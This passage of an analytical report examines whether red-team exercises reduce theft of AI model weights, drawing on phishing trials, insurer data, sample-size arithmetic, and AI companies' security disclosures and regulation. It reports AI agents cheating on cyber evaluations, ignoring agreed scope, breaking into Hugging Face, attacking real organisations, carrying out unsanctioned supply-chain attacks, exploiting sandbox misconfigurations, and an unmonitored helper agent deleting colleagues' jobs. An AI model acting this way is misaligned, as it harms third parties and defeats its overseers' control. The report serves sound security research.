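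The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI leaves the lab* warns that tests in synthetic environments give only a limited understanding of real-world use. AISI has found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, so evaluators need to check how an agent got a high score. AISI plans to add active defences to its cyber ranges.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are as hard for their developers to monitor as stolen ones. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the best open-weight model tested, GLM-5.2, performed about as well as leading closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. On a multi-step test called The Last Ones, it kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. A full run cost an estimated $46, so an opportunistic professional hacker with the $10,000 budget of RAND's OC2 class could pay for more than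 200.

If open-weight models stayed 4 to 7 months behind, one comparable to the first Mythos Preview would appear between August and November 2026. AISI warns that its results do not predict whether open-weight models will match that jump.

These changes make an old exercise a poor guide to present risk. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of hacking task an agent can reliably complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate it grows nearly sixfold in a year, and the newest models have exceeded the trend. A company that withstood testers imitating a crime syndicate in 2024 may now face small groups with some of the same abilities. It should repeat the exercise with testers who use current models. Agents narrow the gap between criminals and states less, because a criminal with a good model still can't buy a chip supplier or compel people to hand over their zero-days.

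AI testers may also ignore the agreed scope, which human testers rarely do. OpenAI's agents did so when they broke into Hugging Face. AISI has disclosed that agents in one of its routine cyber tests took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. It also found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

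An AI agent working near the real weights could exceed its instructions and cause the theft that the exercise is meant to prevent. In one part of the test on its own platform, AISI had a security researcher approve each action before the model took it. This is safer, but it requires a skilled person throughout the test, so a company can run such tests far less often.

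## What studies in other industries have measured

No published study, in AI or any other industry, appears to have tested red-team exercises convincingly. That would mean running them every year at a random half of a large group of companies, running none at the rest, and comparing the number of real break-ins in each half. Researchers have run large randomised trials of phishing drills, though, and insurers have compared the defences of clients who made claims with those of clients who did not.

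### Trials of phishing drills

Many employers run phishing drills in which an employee who clicks the link in a simulated phishing email lands on a web page that explains the mistake. In 2023 UC San Diego Health, a California hospital system, randomly split 19,789 employees into five groups and sent each person one simulated phishing email a month for eight months. People who clicked saw some form of lesson in four of the groups and only an error page in the control group.

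Ho, Mirian and colleagues, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, found that trained staff clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than untrained staff. After adjusting for the choice of email and each person's earlier failures, they found that training lowered the odds of clicking by 9.5 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval about 5 to 14 per cent). The training probably helped, but the wording of the email mattered far more. Only 1.8 per cent of recipients clicked in a message about an Outlook password, compared with 30.8 per cent for one about holiday policy. By the eighth month, 56 per cent of staff had clicked at least once.

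Averaged over the ten emails, the click rate was just under 14 per cent without training and about 12 per cent with it. An improvement of this size does little to stop an attacker who needs only one click. If the attacker writes to ten employees who decide independently, training lowers the chance that at least one clicks from 78 per cent to 72 per cent. If the attacker writes to 50, the chance is above 99 per cent with or without training.

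Ho and colleagues think the lessons had so little effect because few staff read them. More than half of the visits to the training pages lasted less than ten seconds, and staff completed only 24 per cent of the lessons. People who finished an interactive lesson had 19 per cent lower odds of clicking afterwards than people who left one unfinished, but they may already have been more careful. Staff who had just taken the hospital's compulsory annual course clicked about as often as those who had taken it a year before.

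*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) reports an earlier trial in which employees offered training fell for simulated phishing emails more often. A company with more than 56,000 employees randomly selected 14,733 of them and sent each one eight simulated phishing emails over 15 months. Half were in groups that saw a training page after a mistake. That half entered passwords or took other dangerous actions 2,730 times, 27 per cent more than the 2,155 times in the untrained half. The training page may have given employees a false sense of security. Of the survey respondents who remembered it, 43 per cent said it had made them feel safe, although only 151 people completed the survey.

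The same trial also tested a short warning that the email program displayed above suspicious messages. The warning cut dangerous actions by two thirds, with 998 among staff who saw it and 2,994 among those who didn't, in groups of about equal size. The benefit outside the trial would probably be smaller, because the company put the warnings only on its imitation emails, so staff may have learned that any email with a warning was dangerous.

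In a six-week trial with 4,554 employees and three simulated phishing emails, Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024) found an improvement after training (*Content, Nudges and Incentives*). But a simple notice that threatened consequences worked at least as well as a lesson, so they attribute the improvement to the reminder rather than the lesson's content. Compulsory training for the most susceptible employees brought no significant improvement.

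Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, repeated the experiment with 12,511 participants at an American financial technology firm and concluded that the training does not work. In an earlier poster on the same project, *Does Phishing Training Work?* (2025), they had reported a more hopeful result, that interactive training increased reporting by 37 per cent compared with the control group. A company therefore has reason to be careful with early results from its own exercises.

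### What carries over to red-team exercises

Small effects from phishing lessons do not show that red-team exercises have small effects. A phishing lesson tries to change a person's behavior and stops working when the person forgets it. A red-team exercise also finds a working attack route that the company can close, and a repair to a server lasts whether or not anyone remembers the exercise. The warning tested by Lain and colleagues is closer to what a company does after a red team's report, because it changed the system everyone used. It worked much better than the lesson in the same trial.

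The part of an exercise that trains defenders is more like a drill. Defenders have better reasons to pay attention than a nurse who has clicked a link between patients, because catching intruders is their job. Replaying the attack with the testers also takes much longer than ten seconds. It is unclear whether defenders learn more as a result, because nobody seems to have compared trained and untrained security teams in a randomised trial.

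The trials also show that a company can easily mistake an easier test for progress. At the hospital, 17 times as many people fell for the most effective email as for the least effective one. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) took a baseline in January 2024, before any compulsory training, and sent more than 13,000 emails over the year without showing anyone the same template twice. Fresh templates stop people from recognising an email, but without an untrained group for comparison, a fall in clicks since January could mean only that later emails were less tempting. Similarly, if one year's red team reaches the weights and the next year's does not, the company may have improved its security or hired less skilled testers.

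Selection causes a further problem. Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, analysed 17 drills that a research university sent to 19,341 employees. People who clicked on one email, and therefore saw the lesson, clicked on the next one 20 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for people who had not clicked. Part of this gap exists because some people always click more than others. After statistical adjustments, a click raised the chance of another click by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points. Since every click came with a lesson, the data cannot separate the effect of clicking from the effect of the lesson.

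Companies select themselves for red-team exercises too. Some order one because they have just had a break-in, and CBEST includes firms that are recovering from an incident. If these firms suffer more breaches afterwards, the cause may be the weakness that led to the test.

### What insurers know

*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (Woods and Seymour, 2024) reviewed 18 studies of real organisations, 11 from industry and seven from universities. The best predictors of an incident were how much of an organisation's network was open to attack and how slowly it installed patches. Coalition, an insurer, found that clients with at least one unresolved critical weakness were 33 per cent more likely to make a claim, and that clients running software no longer supported by its vendor were 3.69 times as likely to do so.

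Red teams often report these faults, which is some evidence that acting on their reports prevents break-ins. But an automated scan can find most of these faults for far less money, so the studies support scanning and patching more strongly than hiring elite testers. The studies may also miss what elite testers add, because researchers mostly studied what they could see from outside a company's network.

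None of the results Woods and Seymour describe isolates the effect of penetration tests or red-team exercises. The closest is from IBM, which compared 26 factors with the cost of a data breach and found that having and testing a response plan ranked third for savings. IBM's figures concern the cost of a breach that has already happened, and reducing that cost would not recover stolen weights.

Marsh, an insurance broker, compared its clients' answers to a security questionnaire with their claims. The table shows some of the resulting ratios. The last column uses each ratio to calculate how much the security measure would reduce claims if it caused the whole difference.

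| Measure | Chance of a claim without the measure, as a multiple of the chance with it | Implied reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Hardening (removing or locking down features that attackers could use) | 5.58 | 82% |
| Strict control of administrators' accounts | 2.92 | 66% |
| Monitoring of individual computers | 2.23 | 55% |
| Security training for staff | 1.76 | 43% |
| Email filtering | 1.56 | 36% |
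| Second proof of identity at login | 1.44 | 31% |

The last column is unreliable, as the figure for training shows. It is hard to believe that training prevents 43 per cent of claims when the randomised trials found that phishing lessons helped slightly or did harm. The gap may arise partly because the trials measured clicks rather than claims, and because security training covers more than email, but it is more likely that companies that train their staff also do many other things well. Ho and colleagues cite a study of 7,089 Korean organisations in which those that spent more time on training had fewer incidents, but it has the same weakness.

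Requiring a second proof of identity had a surprisingly weak association with claims in Marsh's data, the weakest of any measure, even though it reduced the risk of compromise by 99 per cent in a study of Microsoft accounts. Woods and Seymour suggest that companies may apply it inconsistently, or that Marsh's clients face more capable attackers. An attacker who cannot get into a protected account can also look for an unprotected one or avoid the login altogether.

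Insurers save money when clients avoid claims, so they have a reason to get this research right, but they also want to look expert to customers, and their reports often leave out the methods. Woods and Seymour both list affiliations with Coalition, whose claims data they use. They find it somewhat reassuring that the best-supported measures are routine maintenance rather than products for sale.

Claims data also leave out thefts that the client doesn't notice. Clients usually notice a loss because their computers have stopped working or their money is gone, so a spy who copies a model's weights and leaves everything running would not lead to a claim.

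### Why companies that test more may be breached more

Large companies have more to attack and more money for testing. Woods and Seymour cite a study of web-hosting providers in which the number of addresses and domains explained 71 per cent of the variation in abuse, while dozens of security indicators explained only another 3 per cent. Banks invest heavily in security but still suffer many incidents because so many criminals target them.

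To see how much this can distort a comparison, suppose that exercises cut every company's risk of a breach by a fifth. Suppose also that most of 100 famous companies run exercises, while most of 100 obscure companies do not.

| | Companies that run exercises | Their yearly risk | Companies that don't | Their yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | 80 | 8% | 20 | 10% |
| Obscure | 20 | 1.6% | 80 | 2% |
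| All | 100 | 6.7% | 100 | 3.6% |

When all the companies are pooled, those that run exercises suffer almost twice as many breaches as those that don't, even though the exercises help every company that runs them. Researchers can correct for fame or revenue by comparing similar companies, but they can't easily correct for how much a foreign intelligence service wants what a company has.

Budget and good management usually bias the result the other way, making a security measure look more effective than it is. In one set of ransomware cases that Woods and Seymour discuss, 69 per cent of organisations that required a second proof of identity paid the ransom, compared with 81 per cent of those that did not. A second proof of identity does not help recover locked files, so the organisations that required one were probably better run and had better recovery plans. Red-team exercises are expensive,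 so organisations that run them are likely to be better run too.

Breaches that nobody notices add a third distortion. Suppose exercises cut the true yearly risk of a breach from 10 per cent to 8 per cent and also teach defenders to notice 75 per cent of breaches instead of 50 per cent. Companies that run exercises would then record breaches at a yearly rate of 6 per cent and the others at 5 per cent. The exercises would appear to increase risk, even though they reduced it, because defenders noticed more of the breaches.

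Surveys can also count different kinds of exercise as "testing". *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists CBEST and TIBER-EU, which take months, as penetration-testing standards alongside the payment card industry's security rules and a general guide from NIST. Security Magazine's *Cyber leaders say penetration testing is not foolproof* describes a survey of large enterprises, commissioned by the security company CyCognito, in which 70 per cent used penetration tests to measure their security but only 38 per cent tested more than half of their exposed systems in a year. If one in ten companies that test ran full exercises that halved its breaches, and the other nine ran tests that achieved nothing, the average benefit of testing would be a 5 per cent reduction in breaches.

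### No outcome evaluation of CBEST or TIBER-EU

Financial supervisors are in the best position to find out whether full exercises work, since they have run them for years on firms that must also report serious incidents. None seems to have published a comparison of breaches at tested and untested firms. The Dutch central bank, DNB, says its tests help make the financial sector more resilient, and Danmarks Nationalbank's *TIBER-DK/TLPT* describes "concrete learning" from individual tests, but both banks are assessing programmes they run themselves. British regulators keep finding gaps through CBEST, but these findings do not measure how many real attacks failed because of earlier repairs.

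Some of the rules that make firms willing to take part also make the programmes harder to evaluate. According to DNB's *Threat Intelligence Based Ethical Red teaming (TIBER)*, a firm cannot pass or fail a test. Rob Wassink of DNB told the Dutch insurers' association, Verbond van Verzekeraars, that his team does not share test results with the regulator and leaves that to the firm. A firm that feared punishment would have more reason to hide its weak systems from the testers, so the secrecy may well be justified, but it leaves outsiders with little to analyse.

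Supervisors could still study whether the tests reduce breaches, because countries introduced them at different times. The Netherlands developed its programme in 2016, and Denmark began testing in January 2019. A researcher with confidential incident records could check whether breaches fell in each country after its start date. The EU rules also make testing compulsory for firms above certain sizes, so firms just above a threshold could be compared with similar firms just below it. Few firms are close to any threshold, so the estimates would be rough, but they would be better evidence than any now available.

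### Why AI companies' theft records cannot settle the question soon

Suppose exercises halve the yearly chance of weight theft, from 5 per cent (*p*₀) to 2.5 per cent (*p*₁). To detect the difference, a study needs enough company-years, meaning one company observed for one year. The usual standard allows a 5 per cent chance of seeing an effect where none exists and requires an 80 per cent chance (called the power) of seeing one that does. The number needed in each group is approximately

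*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) + *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)] / (*p*₀ − *p*₁)²

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5 per cent and 80 per cent standards. The square of their sum is 7.84. The bracket is 0.0719 and the squared difference is 0.000625, so *n* is about 900.

A study would need 900 company-years with exercises and another 900 without. If ten companies held weights worth stealing and five of them ran exercises, the study would take 180 years, and about 68 thefts would occur in that time.

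| Yearly chance of theft without exercises | With exercises | Company-years needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4% | 6,700 |
| 5% | 2.5% | 900 |
| 5% | 0.5% | 200 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 4,700 |
| 40% | 20% | 80 |

Even if exercises prevented nine in ten thefts, ten companies would need about 40 years to show it. Researchers could get an answer within a couple of decades only if theft is already very common.

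Unnoticed thefts make the effect of exercises harder to detect. If companies discover only half of all thefts, the recorded rates in the main example fall to 2.5 and 1.25 per cent, and the study needs about 1,800 company-years in each group. If exercises also lead companies to discover every theft instead of half, both groups record thefts at 2.5 per cent a year, and no amount of data will show a difference.

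The formula also assumes that every company-year is independent. But one compromised supplier could expose several companies at once, and a company with poor security this year will probably have poor security next year. Attackers and defences would also change greatly during a study that lasted decades.

The hospital trial avoided these problems because it included thousands of employees and counted clicks, which are common and always recorded. Ho and colleagues calculated that they needed 2,095 people in each group for a 90 per cent chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points, and they had almost twice that number. An AI company also has to measure something more common than theft to get an answer in a reasonable time.

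### Measures that could stand in for theft

Returning testers can measure repeat findings by trying everything that worked last time and reporting the share that still works. A low share shows that the company makes repairs and that the repairs hold. However, a company can reach a low share by fixing 19 trivial findings out of 20 and leaving open the one that leads to the weights, so findings that form part of a complete route to the weights should count most. A new instance of an old fault, such as another exposed copy of the weights, should also count as a repeat.

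The total number of findings is less useful, because it falls when testers do a worse job. Two teams working independently can check for this. If one team finds 20 weaknesses, the other finds 15, and 10 of these are the same, the second team has found half of the first team's weaknesses. If it also found about half of all the weaknesses that exist, there are roughly 30, and the two teams together missed about five. The true number is probably higher, since both teams are likely to miss the weaknesses that are hardest to find.

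**Detection time.** Exercises directly measure how long defenders take to notice an intruder, and the phishing research suggests that this measure can be precise with enough trials. In a 15-month trial by Lain and colleagues, about 10 per cent of staff reports of imitation phishing emails arrived within five minutes of delivery, and 30 to 40 per cent within half an hour. They estimated that if phishers emailed 100 people at a company of 1,000, between 8 and 25 would report it, and at least one would probably do so within five minutes.

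A red-team exercise yields only one or two detection times, which are easy to average wrongly. Suppose a company runs four exercises of 84 days each. Defenders notice the testers on day 2 of one and day 4 of another, and never notice them in the other two. The average of the two detection times is three days, which is misleadingly short because it leaves out the exercises where defenders noticed nothing. A fairer estimate divides the total days testers were at large by the number of detections, which gives (2 + 4 + 84 + 84) / 2 = 87 days. This still assumes that defenders could have detected all four teams eventually.

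Detection times can also improve without defenders getting better at detecting real attacks. Defenders may learn to recognise the testers' favourite tools, or hear that an exercise has begun. They may also set their alarms to go off at almost anything, so that they notice the testers quickly but soon start ignoring the alarms because so many are false. A company should therefore record false alarms as well as detection times.

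Testers can record how many days of work and how much money they needed to steal the dummy file. If they succeed every time but now need 100 working days instead of the earlier 20, the company has become harder to steal from, even though a record of successes and failures would show no change.

The effort needed to break in depends on the testers as well as on the company. A returning team will need less time because it already knows the network, while a new team may need more because it is less skilled. Better AI tools can reduce the effort even when the company's security has not changed. That is a real increase in risk, but it doesn't show whether the repairs worked. To separate these causes, the company could have each team attack the same practice network first and compare the results. The measure of effort also has to include help from the control group. Otherwise, an exercise that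 begins with an administrator's password will make the company look easier to rob than it is.

A team that fails has shown only that theft costs more than its budget. A successful attempt shows what one method costs, but a real attacker may know a cheaper one, such as bribery. The same increase in cost also matters more to some attackers than to others. If the cost rose from $100,000 to $2 million, a crime syndicate with the $1 million budget that RAND assumes could no longer afford the theft, but a state with $10 million to spend on one operation still could.

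An AI company could use such measures in its own randomised trial. It would choose half of its comparable research systems at random, have testers attack them, and fix the faults they found. Some months later, a different team would attack all the systems without knowing which had already been tested. If the second team could break into 60 per cent of the untested systems and 30 per cent of the tested ones, about 40 systems in each half would be enough to detect the difference. The company would have to fix any dangerous fault on the untested systems too as soon as it learned of it, which would make the exercises look less effective than they were.

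## What AI companies test, disclose and are required to do

A company can learn about its own security by measuring repeat findings and detection times, but outsiders can learn from those figures only if it publishes them. AI companies have published more about the tests they intend to run than about what those tests found. A promise to hire testers doesn't show that a test took place, and even a company that confirms the test may not say whether the testers got the dummy file out. To judge whether an exercise lowered the risk, outsiders need to know where the testers started, how far they got, when somebody noticed them, and what the company fixed.

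### Anthropic's plans and risk reports

In October 2024, Anthropic described plans to test its security. The plans are still on the page that records changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for protecting increasingly capable models (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic intended to hire various outside red teams and penetration testers to simulate sophisticated attacks, including theft by an insider and an attack through a software supplier. It also planned to test the physical security of its premises and plant fake model weights as decoys. However, it called these descriptions non-binding and didn't say how often it would run the tests.

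The plan was part of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), the stronger set of protections that Anthropic applies to models that might help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Despite the similar name, ASL-3 is not RAND's SL3. Anthropic first used ASL-3 in May 2025, for Claude Opus 4 (*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025).

Anthropic now publishes regular assessments of the dangers from its models. The first, *Risk Report* (2026), came out in February and has an appendix that lists ten controls for weight security. They include limits on how fast data can leave sensitive systems, a second employee's approval for access to the weights, and a fresh login every hour for powerful cloud accounts. The appendix doesn't mention any attempt by testers to defeat these controls, such as by tricking an employee into approving a request for access.

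Anthropic is more open about whom ASL-3 is not meant to stop: state programmes that specifically target the company, about ten non-state groups with state-like resources, and "sophisticated insiders". The appendix defines a sophisticated insider as any insider who has lasting access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access. A researcher who can request access for one afternoon therefore counts as sophisticated, regardless of skill. Among employees, Anthropic claims that ASL-3 protects only against those who have no normal way of reaching the weights.

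RAND's SL3, by contrast, is supposed to stop insiders with legitimate access. Anthropic therefore does not claim to meet SL3 in full. The two-person rule should still hinder a dishonest researcher, but Anthropic does not say how well. An exercise in which a trusted researcher tries to steal a dummy file would help show how well the rule works.

Anthropic published its second risk report on 14 August, covering events up to 15 July. A security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), describes a similar appendix with ten controls and the same exclusions. Anthropic adds that no leading AI developer can yet stop sophisticated insiders or states with new zero-day attacks. It also redacted caveats on six of the ten controls, so outsiders can't tell which six have caveats or whether the caveats are trivial.

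The company expects its weights to become harder to protect because it is adding computing capacity at several providers whose security is uneven, and because AI is improving attackers' abilities faster than defences are maturing. It also expects that better protection against distillation and misuse will give attackers who can no longer get what they want from the service more reason to steal the weights.

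The August report does contain one result from an outside attack test, though on a different target. An employee of METR, the organisation that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, spent three weeks in February and March attacking the system that monitors AI agents inside Anthropic. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the tester found several new weaknesses, and Anthropic has fixed some of them. The test provides little evidence about theft by a human, but it shows that a company can disclose who tested a system, for how long, and whether repairs are finished, without giving attackers instructions. METR's formal review of the February report assessed the section on AI that automates research (METR, 2026), which left the weight-security appendix without a comparable published review.

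Anthropic discovered a gap in its monitoring by accident. An employee set an AI agent to work on a computing cluster that held very sensitive resources, and automatic monitoring covered neither the agent nor the helper agents it started. Staff found out because one helper deleted a large number of other people's jobs. A thief who only copied files would not have left that clue. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have blocked the helpers, but its monitoring of AI agents still doesn't cover every employee or all use of sensitive clusters.

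In early April 2026, before these disclosures, Anthropic decided that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new features, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It also reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that contain weights, and set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. The traffic block is especially relevant to weight theft and is easy to test by trying to send out a dummy file.

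Since developing Mythos Preview, Anthropic has also used its own models to look for weaknesses in the sandboxes (sealed environments) where other models work. When it reviewed recent internal tests run inside its sandbox tools, it found no case of a model breaking out to reach forbidden outside systems, though models had exploited several configuration mistakes. Those models were working on other tasks, so the result may not hold for a thief who is trying to get out.

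### Contractors with access to Mythos Preview

In April 2026 an outsider told Anthropic that people were using its models without permission. A few contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic had exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to get an API key, a secret code that lets a program use a model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) adds that the access lasted several weeks and included Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it. Nobody took weights or customer data, or broke into the company's core network.

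The press had already reported unauthorised use of the same model that month. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), a handful of people in a private online forum gained access on the day Anthropic announced the model's limited release. Fortune (2026) wrote that one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and that the group guessed the model's location using information hackers had obtained in an earlier breach at Mercor, an AI training startup. This may be the same incident Anthropic described in August, but the details differ.

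Using a model through a stolen key is not weight theft, because the weights stay on the company's servers, but the incident shows how slow detection can be. Anthropic learned of the access from a tip after several weeks, though it then responded very quickly. A thief would have needed only 1.4 days to steal the compressed 125-gigabyte file in the earlier example.

It also shows how a company can unintentionally leave something out of scope. According to The Next Web, Anthropic admitted that its February report had not considered its human feedback platforms, where contractors rate and test models, "as a risk surface". Testers who worked from a list of known risks might have skipped these platforms. They would have had a reason to check them if their goal had been to use Mythos Preview without permission by any route.

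Anthropic also conceded that, before April 2026, a hostile person could probably have got such access by being hired at one of its vendors. Getting hired this way is one of the few human intelligence methods a company can lawfully imitate. With the vendor's consent, a tester could apply for a job there under a false identity and see whether anyone noticed.

### The dispute over ASL-3

Critics have questioned whether Anthropic met its own standard for weight security. Its old policy promised that models under ASL-3 would be "highly protected" against most attackers, including criminal groups, corporate espionage teams and the company's own employees. A forum post, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, points out that these attackers include espionage teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. All three companies offer Anthropic's models on cloud machines run by their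 own staff, so one that wanted to steal the weights might not need to break in from outside.

A member of Anthropic's staff replied that this threat was out of scope and cited a 14 May 2025 change to the policy. Until then, the policy excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new wording excluded all sophisticated insiders, whether or not they worked for a state. Anthropic called the revision minor, though the change took effect in the same month as ASL-3.

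The critic was not persuaded. The disagreement is about whether an employee of a cloud provider is an insider. If so, the exclusion applies. Another reading raised in the discussion was that the policy uses "insider" for Anthropic's own workforce and treats cloud providers as suppliers, which would leave the providers' espionage teams in scope. The second reading seems more natural, since the policy names corporate espionage teams and makes no exception for those at companies that hold the weights. Still, Anthropic's staff may always have understood the rule differently.

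An exercise could help settle whether somebody at a cloud provider could take the weights, but not the other part of the dispute, which is what the policy means. Testers would start with a provider administrator's access and try to copy a dummy file. Anthropic could not authorise this alone, and a provider might be reluctant to help prove that its own staff could steal from a customer.

The disputed standard no longer applies in its old form. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped the detailed lists of required controls, which it had found too rigid. According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a review by the blogger thezvi, the new version names RAND's SL4 in its recommendations for the whole industry. SL4 is meant to stop leading state-backed groups, which ASL-3 does not cover.

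### OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

OpenAI has stated more clearly than Anthropic that it has outsiders simulate attacks on its systems. In March 2025 it announced that the security company SpecterOps was running continuous simulated attacks on OpenAI's office, cloud and production systems to find weaknesses and improve detection. OpenAI did not say whether the testers had tried to steal weights, how far they got, or how many of their findings it had fixed.

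If that testing continued, it didn't remove the flaws that OpenAI's own agents used in the summer of 2026, so outsiders can't treat "continuous" testing as evidence that few weaknesses remain. The testers may still have done good work. They may have reported those flaws or closed worse ones, or the research environment may have been outside their scope.

OpenAI also raised the top reward in its bug bounty from $20,000 to $100,000 at that time. This may attract more people to look for flaws, though someone with a rare zero-day could still earn far more by selling it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published the next month, sets out how the company handles dangerous capabilities. In it, OpenAI listed regular outside security audits among its safeguards and anticipated public summaries of the findings.

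Google has had its own red team for more than a decade. Its 2023 report on its AI red team listed model theft among the attacks such a team should try, which makes the report more relevant to weight theft than most company statements. In a 2022 video series, members of Google's red team described an old exercise in which they sent colleagues desk ornaments that plugged into a computer and secretly ran code on it. They used this to reach confidential plans for Google Glass, the company's computerised spectacles. Publishing the story years later gave thieves little help, and it showed that a red team had reached one of the company's most closely guarded secrets.

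The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends RAND's security level SL2 for several kinds of dangerous model and SL4 for one that could fully automate AI research. Testers can check a model's security against these levels, but recommending a level doesn't show that it has been met.

Meta has published the weights of many of its models, so theft is a concern only for those it has not released. In its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, Meta promises that if it considers a model too dangerous to release, it will restrict access to a few experts and prevent theft as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable. Meta also has in-house testers, including a group that attacks other companies' products that Meta relies on. That group could help with the supply chain, where ordinary exercises are weakest.

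xAI, now also known as SpaceXAI, made the boldest claim. In its Risk Management Framework of August 2025, it said its security was sufficient to stop a motivated non-state attacker from stealing its model. RAND would want an elite outside team to attack the system before anyone believed that, and xAI's framework doesn't describe such a test.

### The ratings of December 2026

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below RAND's SL3, citing two unnamed people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not verify the report, and neither company immediately answered its request for comment, according to the Reuters story in Daily Sabah.

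Brianna Rosen, a former official on the White House National Security Council who has studied both companies' security, said they were "not even fully" at SL3. The Free Press Journal (2026), which summarised the article, also quotes Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, who thought the companies should have to do more. Anthropic answered that it had invested heavily in protecting its weights and that governments and companies needed to keep working together. The summary includes no reply from OpenAI.

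The claim is believable, at least for Anthropic, because the company itself does not claim to protect against many of the insiders whom SL3 should stop. But RAND's level depends on the weakest route to the weights, so "just below SL3" could describe very different situations. One company might lack a single measure on RAND's list, such as continuous penetration testing, while another might have an unprotected copy of its weights on a research server.

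The rating also does not show whether exercises reduced the risk. Measuring that requires comparing *p*₀, the chance of theft without exercises, with *p*₁, the chance with them, and a single rating reflects at most *p*₁. Suppose exercises had cut a crime syndicate's chance of success from 60 per cent to 30 per cent. The company might still rate just below SL3, because 30 per cent is probably too high for RAND's standard, and an assessor who saw only that rating would not know that the risk had halved.

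An improved rating would also be hard to interpret, because RAND's list of measures for SL3 includes red-team exercises. If assessors worked through the list, a company could raise its rating by hiring testers, even if the testers found nothing or the company ignored their report. The rating would be better evidence if the assessors had tried to steal a dummy file themselves, but the published accounts don't explain the assessors' method.

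Rosen wants companies to isolate their systems from outside networks, control their supply chains more strictly and give fewer employees access to sensitive information. She also thinks they would benefit from the government's classified threat assessments. These assessments would make exercises more realistic, because testers imitating a state now rely mostly on public information about its methods. The other measures could slow research, which helps explain why a company might leave a known weakness unfixed.

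### What the law requires

European and American rules differ on whether AI companies must undergo simulated cyberattacks. The table shows the main duties of developers of the most capable models.

| Rules | Simulated attack on the company | Outside audit | Description of security |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | The code calls for red-teaming; the Act itself does not | The code calls for outside security reviews in some cases | Signatories tell the EU's AI Office which attackers they aim to stop and how |
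| California's SB 53 | Not required | Not required | The company publishes its approach to securing unreleased weights |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Not required | Not required | The company publishes a similar framework |

The EU's AI Act requires developers to red-team their models, but for their infrastructure it requires only an adequate level of cybersecurity. The code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives more detail. Signatories must set a security goal that covers threats including insiders and outside attackers without state backing, and check that their defences meet it. The code lists red-teaming of networks and premises as one way to check. Signatories can generally use other measures that achieve the same objective, so the duty is less firm than the one on banks under DORA, which sets a minimum of 12 weeks of active attack for their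 tests.

Signing the code is voluntary, though companies that don't sign must show in another way that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter, which contains these measures, and Meta refused to sign.

California's law mainly requires disclosure. A large developer must publish a framework that covers, among other things, how it protects unreleased weights and how it uses outsiders to assess catastrophic risks. It could comply by describing an approach without a red team. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required yearly independent audits, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

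SB 53 can still make a developer's promises binding, because it requires developers to follow their own published frameworks and prohibits materially false statements about doing so. Each violation can bring a penalty of up to $1 million. If a framework promises an outside red-team exercise every year, a developer that fails to hold one could be breaking the law. Cautious lawyers may therefore advise companies to promise less. Anthropic says it addresses the law's requirements in a separate document, so the statements in its risk reports may not all carry the same legal weight.

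The duties to report a theft also differ. Under the EU code, a company must send the AI Office an initial report within five days of learning of a serious cybersecurity breach, including one in which somebody copied the weights. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but the theft of weights counts as one only if it leads to death or injury. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident.

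Anthropic (2026) argued in a June policy proposal that transparency alone is not enough for advanced AI. It still wants every developer to publish a safety framework, an account of each major new model, and a risk report at least every six months. Regular reports would make it easier to see how a company has changed over time, if they included the same measurements each time.

### Publishing test results or keeping them secret

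The strongest reason to keep test results secret is that a thief can use them. A company that discloses it takes 30 days to notice a slow transfer tells thieves how long they have. Results that rank companies also help attackers choose a target. Suppose a state plans to attack one of five companies, and would succeed 80 per cent of the time at the weakest and 40 per cent at each of the others. If it picks at random, its chance of success is 48 per cent. Published results that identify the weakest company would raise that to 80 per cent.

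But publicity may also force the weakest company to improve. If that company caught up with the others before the attack, the state's chance of success would fall to 40 per cent whichever company it attacked. The effect of publicity therefore depends largely on whether the company can finish its repairs before it publishes. A capable state may also already know which company is weakest, in which case secrecy mainly keeps customers and regulators from finding out.

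Openness also helps other companies. According to The Next Web, Anthropic said it disclosed its failures partly so that other developers would look for the same gaps. After discovering that its filters had been off on the feedback platforms, Anthropic thought it more likely than before that it had similar undetected problems. A competitor that uses the same kinds of contractor has good reason to check its own platforms.

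Requiring AI companies to publish test results could make the tests worse. A company that had to disclose every simulated theft that succeeded might hire less aggressive testers or exclude its old research servers from the tests, and then truthfully report that nobody reached the weights.

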